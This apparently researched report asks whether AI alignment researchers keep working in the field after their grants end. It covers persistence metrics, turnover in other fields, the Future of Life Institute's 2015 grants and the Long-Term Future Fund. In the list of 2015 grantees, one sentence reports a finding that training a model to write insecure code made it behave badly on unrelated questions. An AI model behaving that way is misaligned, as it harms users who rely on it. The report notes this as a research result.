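# Do Researchers Keep Working on AI Alignment After Their Grants End?

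## What it means for research to outlast a grant

AI alignment is the field of research concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, though definitions of the term differ. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much current safety research uses a short definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still don't know whether today's systems have goals or values in any coherent sense. The questions in *The Alignment Project*, a call for proposals from the UK's AI Security Institute, include how to stop an AI system from carrying out a dangerous action even when it attempts one, and how to design a system that doesn't attempt it.

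Most of the money comes from philanthropists, and most of that from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by a platform for small public grants, puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at about $409 million. The next largest funder in its table, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million, and all the others together gave well under half of Coefficient's sum. These totals include AI policy, security and training as well as alignment. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from a research training programme in Berkeley, gives a narrower figure of more than $150 million in 2025 from Coefficient's technical safety team. Governments and AI companies pay for some of the rest, sometimes jointly.

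Most of the money reaches researchers as a project grant or a training fellowship. A project grant pays for a piece of research. UK AISI reports that the Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in amounts from £50,000 to £1 million. The applicants work at universities, non-profits or companies. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute pays them monthly in arrears, against reports on agreed milestones. Neither side has any further obligation to the other after the last milestone is done.

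A fellowship pays for a person to learn. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes fellows ranging from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with twenty years of experience. Some fellowships last much longer and support a doctorate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) names 14 people, chosen from 240 applicants. Funders of both kinds of fellowship hope that fellows will make a career in the field, and the research done during the fellowship is partly practice.

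Coefficient Giving runs separate programmes for building capacity and for technical research. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers courses, mentoring and events, partly to increase the number of careers devoted to these problems. It largely excludes technical research, though the funder concedes that the line can be fuzzy. The line is fuzziest in universities, where a project grant often pays the wages of doctoral students, who learn the field while they produce results.

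One test of this is whether new entrants, meaning funded researchers who had not worked on alignment before the award, are still working on it some years after the money ends. The Alignment Project sought out such people, with UK AISI inviting those from other fields "who may have never considered this topic before". If they have stayed, the grant may have built lasting capacity, meaning people, posts and skills that remain without it. If they have returned to their earlier work, the grant paid for a project. That can be worthwhile, and any good results keep their value, but it falls short for a funder that wanted a bigger field. The test tells us very little about veterans, since someone who had worked on alignment for ten years before the award would probably have carried on regardless.

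Researchers can also move away from a topic while the grant is still running. Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists for *Why researchers change direction* and found that changes of direction between award and publication were common. Some followed failed experiments or chance discoveries, while others were imposed by institutions, which moved malaria researchers onto COVID, for example. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, and the findings may not apply to alignment, but Coburn's advice to funders is still relevant. She says those who want to set a direction will probably have to do more than fund a topic, and suggests flexible terms, support for collaboration and longer-term stability.

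### Four meanings of "staying"

In the plainest sense, research outlasts a grant when the researcher keeps publishing on alignment, which anyone can check with a list of grantees and an index of papers. Continued publication shows that the researcher's interest outlived the money, but not that the money created the interest. Papers also take time to appear, so some that come out after the award ends are still its product. It is also hard to decide which papers are about alignment, because definitions differ. Under one of the definitions in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), an AI system is aligned when it reliably does the tasks its users give it. A grantee who joins a company and makes its chatbot better at following instructions is still in the field by that definition, but has left it by one closer to the Alignment Project's questions about dangerous actions.

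A grant can also train new alignment researchers, even if that was not its stated purpose. Suppose a professor of software verification takes an alignment grant, finishes the project and returns to verification, while two of her doctoral students take jobs at alignment organisations. A count that follows only the professor would record a loss, although the field has gained two people. Evaluators need the students' names to detect this, and public grant lists often name only the lead researcher.

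The third possible outcome is that the institution keeps a post or a group. For example, a university might use its own budget to pay for an alignment lectureship that the original funder used to support. The post can then outlast the person who first held it. This is the strongest evidence of lasting capacity among the four outcomes, unless the university was going to create the post anyway.

Institutions seem to stay longer than individuals. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports that at the Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems, an AI conference, on average 16% of authors returned from one edition to the next, against 46.5% of institutions. Part of that gap exists because a university counts as returning if any one of its researchers does. Still, counting only individuals would miss much of the involvement that continues.

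Finally, the researcher may stay in alignment only because another alignment funder now pays for the work. This can also be true of someone who publishes steadily, so it is more a qualification of the other outcomes than an alternative to them. In this case, the first grant made the researcher someone another funder wanted to support, but the work will continue only as long as that funder stays interested.

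Academic scientists commonly depend on one grant after another, and people don't generally take this as a sign that their fields lack capacity. The funders' independence from one another matters more, and in alignment they overlap a great deal. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of FAR.AI, an alignment research group, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, according to Manifund.

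According to the same digest, Coefficient handed its career-transition grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, in September 2026, along with money to support them. A newcomer could now train at MATS, which Coefficient has funded, switch careers on a BlueDot grant and then take a job at FAR.AI. Coefficient's money would be behind all three steps, even though they look like separate endorsements.

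### The persistence rate and excess persistence

The persistence rate is the share of all funded people who still work on alignment a stated number of years after their award ended. The denominator includes people who can no longer be traced, because a rate based only on survey respondents will often be too high. The rate needs a stated number of years because it usually falls with time, and people whose awards ended last month have no outcome yet.

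Nobody can tell from this rate alone what the grant changed. For that an evaluator needs a comparison group, meaning similar people who did not get the grant. Rejected applicants are the usual choice, because they wanted to do the same kind of work at the same time. Then:

*excess persistence = persistence rate among grantees − the same rate in the comparison group*

In an invented example, a funder makes awards to 100 applicants and rejects 100 others. Three years after the awards end, 70 of the grantees and 60 of the rejected applicants still work on alignment. The persistence rate is 70%, and the excess persistence is ten percentage points. The grant accounts for at most those ten points, since 60 of 100 similar people stayed without it. The true effect is probably smaller, because the funder chose the applicants who looked most promising and committed, and such people would tend to stay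 longer even without the money.

The ten-point gap may not be a ceiling on the grants' effect if rejected applicants also benefited from them. Some may have stayed because grantees hired them, or because the grants made alignment a respectable subject in their departments. The grants would then be responsible for part of the 60%, and the gap would understate their effect. Rejected applicants who found another alignment funder raise a different problem. The gap still measures what this particular grant added, but it no longer shows how many people would have stayed without any alignment money.

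This way of counting changes the cost per researcher. If each hypothetical award was $100,000, the funder spent $10 million, or about $143,000 for each of the 70 researchers who stayed. If we count only the ten who may have stayed because of the grant, the cost is $1 million each. Neither figure includes the value of the research itself, so neither shows whether the programme was worth funding.

A low persistence rate can also go with a larger effect. Suppose the funder in the example recruits only new entrants, and three years later 25% of grantees work on alignment, compared with 5% of rejected applicants. Three quarters of the grantees have left, but the excess is 20 percentage points, twice what it was before. A funder can also achieve a high persistence rate by backing people who would have stayed anyway.

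Small samples make these comparisons harder. If 70 of 100 grantees and 60 of 100 people in a comparison group kept working on alignment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about -3 to 23 percentage points, so even a perfectly run comparison of that size could not rule out that the grant had no effect. Many alignment cohorts are much smaller. One departure among the Cooperative AI Foundation's 14 doctoral fellows would change the retention rate by about seven points.

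### How many researchers leave anyway

People leave every field, so a persistence rate means little without some idea of how many usually do. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) linked computer science papers to their authors on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication. Of the 155,620 authors who posted a computer science paper there in 2021, 87,539 (56%) posted none in 2025, even though the number of active authors in the field nearly doubled over those four years.

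The people absent in 2025 had mostly been minor contributors. Li and colleagues split the credit for each paper equally among its authors and found that those absent in 2025 had produced about 0.34 of a paper each in 2021, against 0.70 for those who continued. A single blank year is also weak evidence that someone has left, because 36,574 of the 2025 authors had posted before 2021, posted nothing in 2021 and then returned.

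The figures on newcomers are more interesting for training programmes. Li and colleagues followed people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022, and separated those who started with an established co-author from those whose whole team was new.

| First paper written with | People | Published again within three years | Published in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An established co-author | 158,870 | 70.7% | 41.4% |
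| Newcomers only | 15,331 | 51.5% | 27.7% |

Researchers who start out with an experienced co-author tend to stay in the field longer, and a mentored fellowship offers roughly that kind of start. This doesn't show that the co-author caused them to stay, because experienced researchers pick promising students and tend to work in places where a second paper is easier to write.

The share of people who "stayed" also depends heavily on the definition. In the table, 70.7% stayed if a paper in any of the three years counts, but only 41.4% of the same people stayed if the paper must be from the third year. That 29-point difference is nearly three times the effect in the invented example above.

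Smaller communities lose people even faster, at least by their own counts. In *Fifteen Years of Learning Analytics Research*, Švábenský, Borchers and colleagues (2026) examined every full and short paper at the main conference on learning analytics, the study of data about learners. Of its 2,033 authors, 1,440, or about 71%, have appeared only once. Some of them joined too recently to have had much time to return, but the share is still about two thirds when everyone who first appeared in 2023 or later is left out. Apart from the first cohort, in 2011, which returned at an unusually high rate, between 15% and 30% of newcomers published there again within three years, and between 20% and 45% within five.

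The available figure for Japanese astronomy counts arrivals instead of departures. *Demographic dynamics of the Japanese astronomy and astrophysics publication community during 1996-2025* (2026) reports that in a typical year, about a quarter of active authors had published nothing in the previous five years. Only 8.5% of that quarter were returning authors, which suggests that five years without publishing is a much more reliable sign of departure than one year.

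These percentages can't be compared directly with a survey of former fellows, because the two measure different things. A paper count records whether a name appears in one place in one period, while a career survey records what someone does for a living. A former fellow who joins a government institute or a company's internal safety team may work on alignment all week and publish nothing, so the survey would count that person as having stayed and the paper count would not. A higher figure in the survey therefore wouldn't show that alignment keeps its people unusually well.

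The populations also differ, because many people who appear on computer science papers never meant to make a career of the field. Among the arXiv newcomers of 2024, 26,104 had previously published only outside computer science, and about 40% of those came from the life sciences and medicine. A doctor who helps with one paper on reading scans and then returns to her patients hasn't abandoned a career in computer science. Fellows applied to work on alignment and won their places over other applicants, so they ought to stay in their field longer than the average co-author, whether or not their programme is good.

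One difference has the opposite effect. Computer science is much larger than alignment, and Li and colleagues count a researcher who drops alignment for computer vision as having stayed in the field. Measured by topic, ordinary turnover would be higher than 56%, perhaps much higher. Because these distortions run in opposite directions and nobody has measured their size, there is no way to convert one kind of rate into the other. A fair comparison would apply the same rule over the same years to grantees and to similar researchers who did not get the grant.

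## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, issued the first public call for alignment research proposals in 2015 and chose 37 teams that summer. The one-year awards ended in 2016 and the three-year awards in 2018, so there are now eight to ten years of later careers to examine, more than for any other call. However, the most detailed assessment from a funder dates from April 2017, when most of the teams were still receiving money.

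### From a conference to 37 teams

The call came out of the institute's conference in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015. About 80 AI researchers, business leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics attended, according to the institute's review of its year (Conn 2015). Nearly all of them signed an open letter asking for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then announced a $10 million gift for such research, and the institute set aside about $6 million of it for a first round of grants.

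At least one of the grant winners had helped to write the research agenda. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, the letter and its list of research priorities were first drafted by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute; and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford. Russell later won a project grant. Dewey helped to administer the call, then joined one of its two funders and took part in reviewing the results.

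That funder was the Open Philanthropy Project, now called Coefficient Giving, which was then attached to the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains the project's reasons for contributing. The project's staff saw the round as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. After reading the first proposals, they decided that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded and added $1,186,000.

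Musk's gift had to be paid out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so the institute could not spend all of it if it funded any one-year or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy's extra money covered the gap. Its staff also asked some applicants to spread shorter projects over a longer period, and many agreed. The length of a 2015 award therefore depends partly on Musk's payment schedule, which matters to anyone counting years from the date the award ended.

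Nearly 300 teams applied and about one in eight succeeded. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists all 37 lead researchers and announces about $7 million for them in total; the institute's programme page now gives the sum awarded as $6.5 million. The largest award by far was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Four conference and education grants totalled about $450,000. That left roughly $5 million for 32 research projects, or about $160,000 each on average.

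Only some of these projects were about alignment in a narrow sense. On a rough reading of the 32 summaries, about a dozen dealt with what an AI system values or pursues, for example by learning human preferences from behaviour, building in ethical rules, or keeping a system safe when it modifies itself. Another ten or so were about reliability, such as proving that software meets its specification or getting a vision system to recognise when its answer is probably wrong. The rest covered law, economics, weapons, financial markets and forecasting. A researcher funded to study automated trading who still studies it has continued the same work, but few people would call it alignment.

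### Open Philanthropy's review

In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Dewey and his colleague Howie Lempel reviewed the grant after a year and a half of research. They treated it mainly as an attempt to grow the field, and admitted that this made its success hard to assess. The institute had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy used these figures as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered the ideas. It thought its own money had probably added little to the totals, since the call would have gone ahead anyway.

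The more useful part is a sorting of the projects by how promising they looked and whether they needed the call.

| Open Philanthropy's description | Projects | Would the work have happened without the call? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No view given |
| Promising enough that it might have paid for them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some of them |
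| Run by people or organisations in the effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely for similar projects |
| Training in reasoning skills, and a related summer programme for students | 2 | No view given |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members were already worried about advanced AI in 2015. If the groups don't overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 projects, and Open Philanthropy didn't describe the other eight.

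Nine projects, about a quarter of the total, combined promise with a clear need for the money. They are probably the best place to look for capacity that the grant call created. Open Philanthropy did not name them, to avoid harming anyone's reputation, so outsiders can't check on them. Dewey also had low confidence in the judgments, since nobody at Open Philanthropy had evaluated the projects in depth. He was assessing a programme that he had helped to run, and the institute's staff read the text before publication. His sorting may still be right, but it should be treated as an informed insider's impression.

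Open Philanthropy also tried to identify which projects would not have been funded without its contribution. About eight of the 37 had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. Based on their first-year reports, six of these seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy's staff also believed that four projects were funded because of Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers. He had argued for 11 proposals in the first round of review, of which ten advanced and four won grants.

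The reviewers were surprised at how cheap the research was. Many projects ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than they expected a single graduate student to cost. Part of the explanation, according to GiveWell's 2015 account, is that the institute had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Several applicants considered withdrawing because of the effort involved for so little money. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds, possibly for this reason, and Open Philanthropy thought this might help explain why the winners included relatively little deep learning.

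Grants that can't pay for a student are a serious problem for a funder hoping to build a field. A professor can pay the student from another budget for a while, but the student's main funder will then have a say in the thesis topic.

The payment schedule also made hiring harder. Because of how the institute received its own money, it paid out the "multi-year" grants as consecutive one-year grants. Grantees told Open Philanthropy that real multi-year awards would have made it easier to plan research and hiring, and to get their universities to approve the plans. Open Philanthropy called this a minor lesson. It may be minor for project management, but a doctoral student needs several years of support, and few supervisors will promise that on a grant that comes up for renewal every year.

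Open Philanthropy's staff had also become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address" AI safety while the researchers carry on with what they would have done anyway. The call for proposals, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page, may have encouraged this a little. It asked finalists to explain how their projects fitted into their present research programmes, which gave them a reason to say the fit was close. One funded project extended a verification tool that its lead researcher had already built and used on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. That may be excellent safety work, and more likely to succeed than something started from nothing. But if the same person is still improving the same tool ten years later, the grant is unlikely to be the reason.

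### Why a review in 2017 could not measure persistence

Most of the awards began around September 2015, and many ran for three years. In April 2017 the researchers on those three-year awards still had about 17 months of funding left. Their grants are the simplest explanation for any safety work they were doing that spring, so even a careful review could not yet measure whether they would continue after the funding ended.

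A few awards had already finished. The institute gave AI Impacts, a project that researches when and how advanced AI might arrive, $49,310 for one year. According to Grace (2015), *New funding for AI Impacts*, this and a smaller sum from the Future of Humanity Institute were enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. That award had ended about seven months before the review. Open Philanthropy didn't separate the finished awards from the running ones, and a handful of cases over seven months would have shown very little anyway.

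The figures in the review cover output during the award, and they are less precise than they appear. The Future of Life Institute lists 43 publications for the programme, presumably the same 43 that Open Philanthropy cites as peer-reviewed, but the list includes two technical reports, a working paper and several preprints. One of the technical reports is from 2013, two years before the call for proposals. The workshop count includes workshops that grantees attended as well as those they organised, so a few active people can add a lot to it. The institute's page also lists 19 talks and panels by Russell alone between November 2015 and June 2016.

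Even a later review would have to account for papers funded by an award but published after it ended. It is also hard to tell when an award ended. If a team received consecutive one-year grants, the award ended with the last renewal, and the planned end date in the announcement may be wrong for any team that stopped early.

Grantees had to report once a year only while the funding lasted, and nobody had arranged to follow up later. Open Philanthropy's staff said in 2015 that they expected the main benefits to come through the long-term development of the field, and that they did not think they would be able to judge with confidence how far the projects were succeeding. They planned to track research output such as publications and conference presentations.

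Open Philanthropy noticed some effects that a count of grantees would miss. Russell had persuaded the US National Science Foundation to put similar language into one of its calls, and an official there had contacted him partly because of the institute's open letter. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link between the publicity around the grants and a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no specific evidence of one. If either connection is real, the 2015 call may have led to more safety funding than it provided itself. These effects could last even if all 37 teams had returned to their old subjects.

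### Where the lead researchers went

Many of the grantees were not new to AI alignment, so any attempt to trace the teams has to start by identifying those who were. The eight grants to the effective altruism community went to people whom Open Philanthropy expected to do similar work even without the funding. Katja Grace was already leading AI Impacts when she won her award. Benja Fallenstein's project was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley devoted to the alignment problem, and proposed in part to continue work the group had begun.

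At least six of the 37 were still working on alignment, or close to it, in 2024 or later:

- Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 and became president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in 2025.
- Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, and in 2024 became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.
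- Katja Grace and AI Impacts published a survey of thousands of AI researchers in 2024.
- Owain Evans leads Truthful AI, a research group that found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions.
- Jacob Steinhardt, whose 2015 award paid for a summer programme for gifted school students, co-founded Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems.
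- Vincent Conitzer, who had a grant to build moral judgment into AI, directs a lab on cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon and argued in 2024 that the theory of collective choice should guide alignment.

Russell, Christiano and Grace worked on safety before the grant call and stayed. Conitzer is the clearest new entrant who stayed. He came from game theory and the study of voting, and his later work still draws on both. Evans and Steinhardt are harder to place because both were early in their careers in 2015 but already close to the people who cared about the problem. Evans was at Oxford, and Steinhardt was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy by the time of its review.

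The other 31 lead researchers have not been classified. Neither the institute's programme page nor Open Philanthropy's review follows them beyond 2017, and the number of new entrants who later dropped the subject is unknown. Some of the 31 have surely stayed, since these six are only the easiest to find. The persistence rate for this call, the oldest in alignment, could therefore be anywhere from 16% (the six researchers' share of the total) to 100%, a range too wide to be useful.

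Finding the other 31 would take a few days, but classifying them would take longer. Thomas Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning at Oregon State University, illustrates the difficulty. His project used anomaly detection to study how a system can act cautiously when it meets something its designers never anticipated. In February 2016 he gave his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society in the field, on "Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence". The 2015 call asked for AI that is robust or beneficial, so by its terms any later paper of his on anomaly detection counts as continued work on alignment. If alignment is defined more narrowly, as concerning the goals a system pursues, he may never have worked on it. About ten of the projects were like his, so the choice of definition could greatly change the persistence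 rate for the whole group.

Looking up the lead researchers would also miss most of the people who did the work. Of the 43 publications the institute lists, 33 have a first author who is not one of the 37 lead researchers. In most of computer science, the first author is usually the person who did most of the research, and is often a student. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for example, was first author on a 2016 paper from Russell's project about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine has to learn what humans prefer. A follow-up that started from those 33 papers might reach a very different answer about what the grants achieved. That answer might also be better, because a student choosing a first specialism is easier to influence than a professor who has spent twenty years in another.

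The largest award, about a fifth of the money announced in 2015, went to a policy centre based mainly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the university closed in April 2024. The institute's former staff could continue their work elsewhere, and their published research remains.

### Who paid for the later work

The Future of Life Institute asked for research that "would otherwise go unperformed" because it was too speculative or too long-term for the usual funders. It told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation, DARPA or a company's research budget. This was a reasonable way to avoid paying for work that others would have funded, but it also meant that a team whose award ended in 2018 was likely to have few places to apply for money to continue.

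The obvious source of further funding was the institute itself. Its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* announced a second round for projects starting on 1 September 2018, about when three-year awards from the first round were due to end. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million and the institute gave out $2 million, about 4% of the amount requested. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, said in the announcement (Future of Life Institute, 2018) that the first round had covered a diverse set of topics and that the new one would concentrate on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A 2015 grantee working on financial markets or liability law would have had trouble fitting that focus.

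So anyone who stayed in the field after 2018 probably needed a salaried job that already allowed the work or a new funder who cared about safety. Open Philanthropy was the most important of these funders. By April 2017 it had made separate grants to the Center for Applied Rationality and to its summer programme, the two training projects from the 2015 list. It had also given Russell's new centre at Berkeley about $5.5 million in 2016, nearly five times its whole contribution to the 2015 call. Russell's continued work is poor evidence for what a modest project grant can do alone, because he was committed beforehand, he had tenure, and his centre received a much larger sum while his first award was still running.

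The early grants may still have helped people who were already in the field. Grace wrote in July 2015 that her two small grants meant AI Impacts was "no longer in urgent need of support", which suggests that it had been. A project with one part-time researcher can easily close for lack of $50,000. If the award kept it alive until bigger funders took an interest, it had a real effect on persistence, even though Grace was not a newcomer. The same could be true of Christiano or Evans, who were not yet established, but it seems much less likely for a full professor.

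There is less evidence about new entrants. Conitzer is one strong case, and there may well be others among the 31. Even he may have been interested before he received the grant, since he had to think of the project before he could apply. The natural comparison is with the roughly 260 teams that the institute turned down, but their names are confidential; Open Philanthropy said in 2015 that it could not share the rejected proposals. The institute presumably still has the list, and a research assistant could use it to find out in a few weeks how many of the funded and rejected applicants work on safety today.

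## Small grants to individuals: the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund

The 2015 grants went mostly to people who already had posts. The Long-Term Future Fund, which ran on donations and concentrated on AI risk in its last years, often paid one person to do a few months of research or study, with no university or employer involved. The fund started in 2017, and its managers decided to close it in 2026. EA Funds, the organisation that housed it, reports that it made more than 820 grants in that time, totalling just under $35 million and averaging a little over $40,000. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, which argues for keeping the fund open, estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work. At that rate, the average grant would last one person about five months.

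Someone living on a six-month stipend has to find another grant or a job, possibly in another field, before the money runs out, whereas a professor whose project grant ends still has a salary. The stipends were also modest. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, started from what the person could earn in industry and subtracted 30%, though he thought the self-employed should get somewhat more to cover insurance and taxes.

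The managers knew that gaps between jobs could push people out of alignment. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), Habryka defended a $30,000 grant to a researcher who had recently left AI Impacts. He argued that when a job doesn't work out, people without savings have to look for short-term income at the expense of research and learning. EA Funds similarly warned in 2026 that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure but less useful job. The secure job would often take them out of alignment, though a PhD might not.

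A persistence rate for these grantees would therefore partly measure how easy it was to find another funder. More of them would stay in the field in a year when alignment money is plentiful, even if they were no more committed than the people who left in a bad year.

### Sempere's check of 23 grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) looks at what became of the grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two forums where people in the field post their work. He mostly did not contact the grantees, partly to save time and partly to find out how much an outsider could learn without asking.

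| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Money | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. If all six grants with very little information did too, the share would be 17 of 23, or 74%. The range is wider when counted by money, from 41% to 76%, because those six grants averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the others.

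Sempere also excluded five grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest. Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the check, had received $70,000 in the April 2019 round, which may be one of the five. Counting those five as unknowns gives a range of 39% to 79%.

The true share is probably somewhat above the bottom of the range. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign that a project had failed. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He didn't say how many, so there is no good way to estimate where in the range the true share lies.

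It's also unclear how good a result 48% would be. Sempere judged each grant by whether it had achieved its own purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed, so a modest project could beat expectations while an ambitious one that achieved more fell short. He put the overall success rate at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share measured by money. He found this "intuitively disappointing", but added that a fund taking the right amount of risk might expect many failures. Nobody had judged another funder's grants in the same way for comparison.

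### Success on a project and staying in the field

None of these figures measures how many grantees kept working on alignment. Sempere would rightly have counted a grant as a success if the grantee finished an excellent paper and then took a job in finance, while someone whose first project failed could have learned from it and still be working on alignment today.

Many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants weren't for alignment. Going by the fund's one-line descriptions, about nine of the 21 grants in its April 2019 round were related to alignment. Three of those paid for online videos or supported organisations, one paid for a training camp, and five, worth $130,000 in total, paid individuals to research or study alignment. The other grants in the round funded projects such as a forecasting website, a biosecurity summit and a workshop on careers in AI governance. Five people are too few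 to reliably estimate how often grantees keep working on alignment.

Sempere published two of his judgments as examples, and they show how much the two measures can differ. The first concerned Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views when he got the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that what really mattered was whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, which is hard to measure. Miles was already making the videos before the grant and had some income from Patreon supporters, so he was not new to the field.

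The other was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for a community centre in Moscow for people interested in effective altruism and careful reasoning. According to Matyuhin, the money kept the centre running until 2020. It then became financially independent and moved its events online, with 100 to 120 registrations a week. The centre outlasted its grant, and Sempere rated it as successful as expected, but it was not an alignment project.

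Sempere showed the other judgments to some of the fund's managers but did not publish them. He thought public evaluations might seem unfair or stressful to grantees and could hurt a researcher who had taken a sensible risk and failed. His judgments were also speculative, so publishing a mistaken one might harm someone. These are good reasons, particularly when an evaluation is about one named person with no institution to share the blame.

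The drawback is that nobody else can check the table. Outsiders can't tell which six grants left too little trace, so they can't search harder for them. They also can't pick out the alignment grants to see whether they did better than the rest. Nor can they use the published figures to find out whether the people behind the eleven successes are still in the field today, or whether those behind the six failures left.

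Sempere also observed that grantees with experience in the kind of work they proposed seemed to have done significantly better. He suggested that people often pursue a direction unpaid and get paid only after showing that they can do it. If this is right, a fund that wanted a high success rate would favour people already in the field over new entrants.

### The fund's later grants

The fund grew quickly after the rounds that Sempere examined. Its departing chair, Asya Bergal, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it made 34 grants in 2020, worth about $1.3 million. Between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues, it made 327 grants and paid out $12.16 million. Many of these grants paid people to learn, including $25,000 for a year spent moving into technical alignment research and $60,000 for an academic philosopher making a similar change.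 These grantees resemble the new entrants of interest here much more closely than most of the 2019 group did.

They are also harder to trace. Of the grantees in that period, 52 (16%) asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million. Even if an outsider found every other grantee, the upper and lower bounds on the persistence rate would still be 16 points apart. The proportion seems to have risen afterwards. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 141 grants over the next eleven months. Of these grantees, 25 asked for anonymity and another 13 have no public report, a total of 27%. Some people early in their careers may not want a search for their name to turn up a grant for work on AI risk.

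Alex Turner, a 2019 grantee, is easy to follow. He was a third-year doctoral student who taught to pay his way, and the fund gave him $30,000 so he could spend more time on alignment. Bergal and colleagues list further grants to him in 2020, 2021 and 2022, then $115,411 in 2023 for a project he led with a small team. The fund had also approved $220,000 for a year of full-time research. Habryka, who recommended the money, disagreed with much of Turner's research direction but thought these were probably among the best grants the fund had made in recent years.

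Turner clearly kept working on alignment, but he was not a new entrant, since he had begun designing methods to limit an AI system's side effects before his first grant. For at least four years, his work continued partly because the same fund kept paying him. The fund itself depended partly on Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45% of its money in 2022.

The fund's own records would support a much better study than any outsider could do. Bergal reported 878 applications and 263 grants between March 2022 and March 2023, which leaves about 600 unsuccessful applications for a comparison group. The managers also rated applications numerically. At the end of 2022 they raised the rating needed for a grant because money was short, and by the new standard they would have rejected 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 they put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants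 that met the new standard.

An evaluator with those ratings could compare applicants who scored about the same, some paid in early 2022 and others turned down or delayed in 2023 because the fund had less money. The difference in the share of each group working on alignment today would give a fair estimate of excess persistence. The estimate would be imperfect because public interest in AI risk rose sharply in 2023, which may have given the later applicants other ways into the field, and some of the delayed grants probably went through in the end.

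No one seems to have published such a comparison, or even a count. In 2023 a reader asked the fund what share of the people it had paid to learn new skills were doing relevant work several years later. Its staff replied that they had nothing public, that informal internal checks suggested such grants were often useful, and that they expected to publish a proper evaluation eventually. The announcement *Closing the LTFF* (2026) contains no figures on what became of the grantees. The most prominent outside assessment, Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, recommended the fund as a top-rated option and cited the quality of its applicants. It was meant to help donors choose where to give, which doesn't require knowing where former grantees work.

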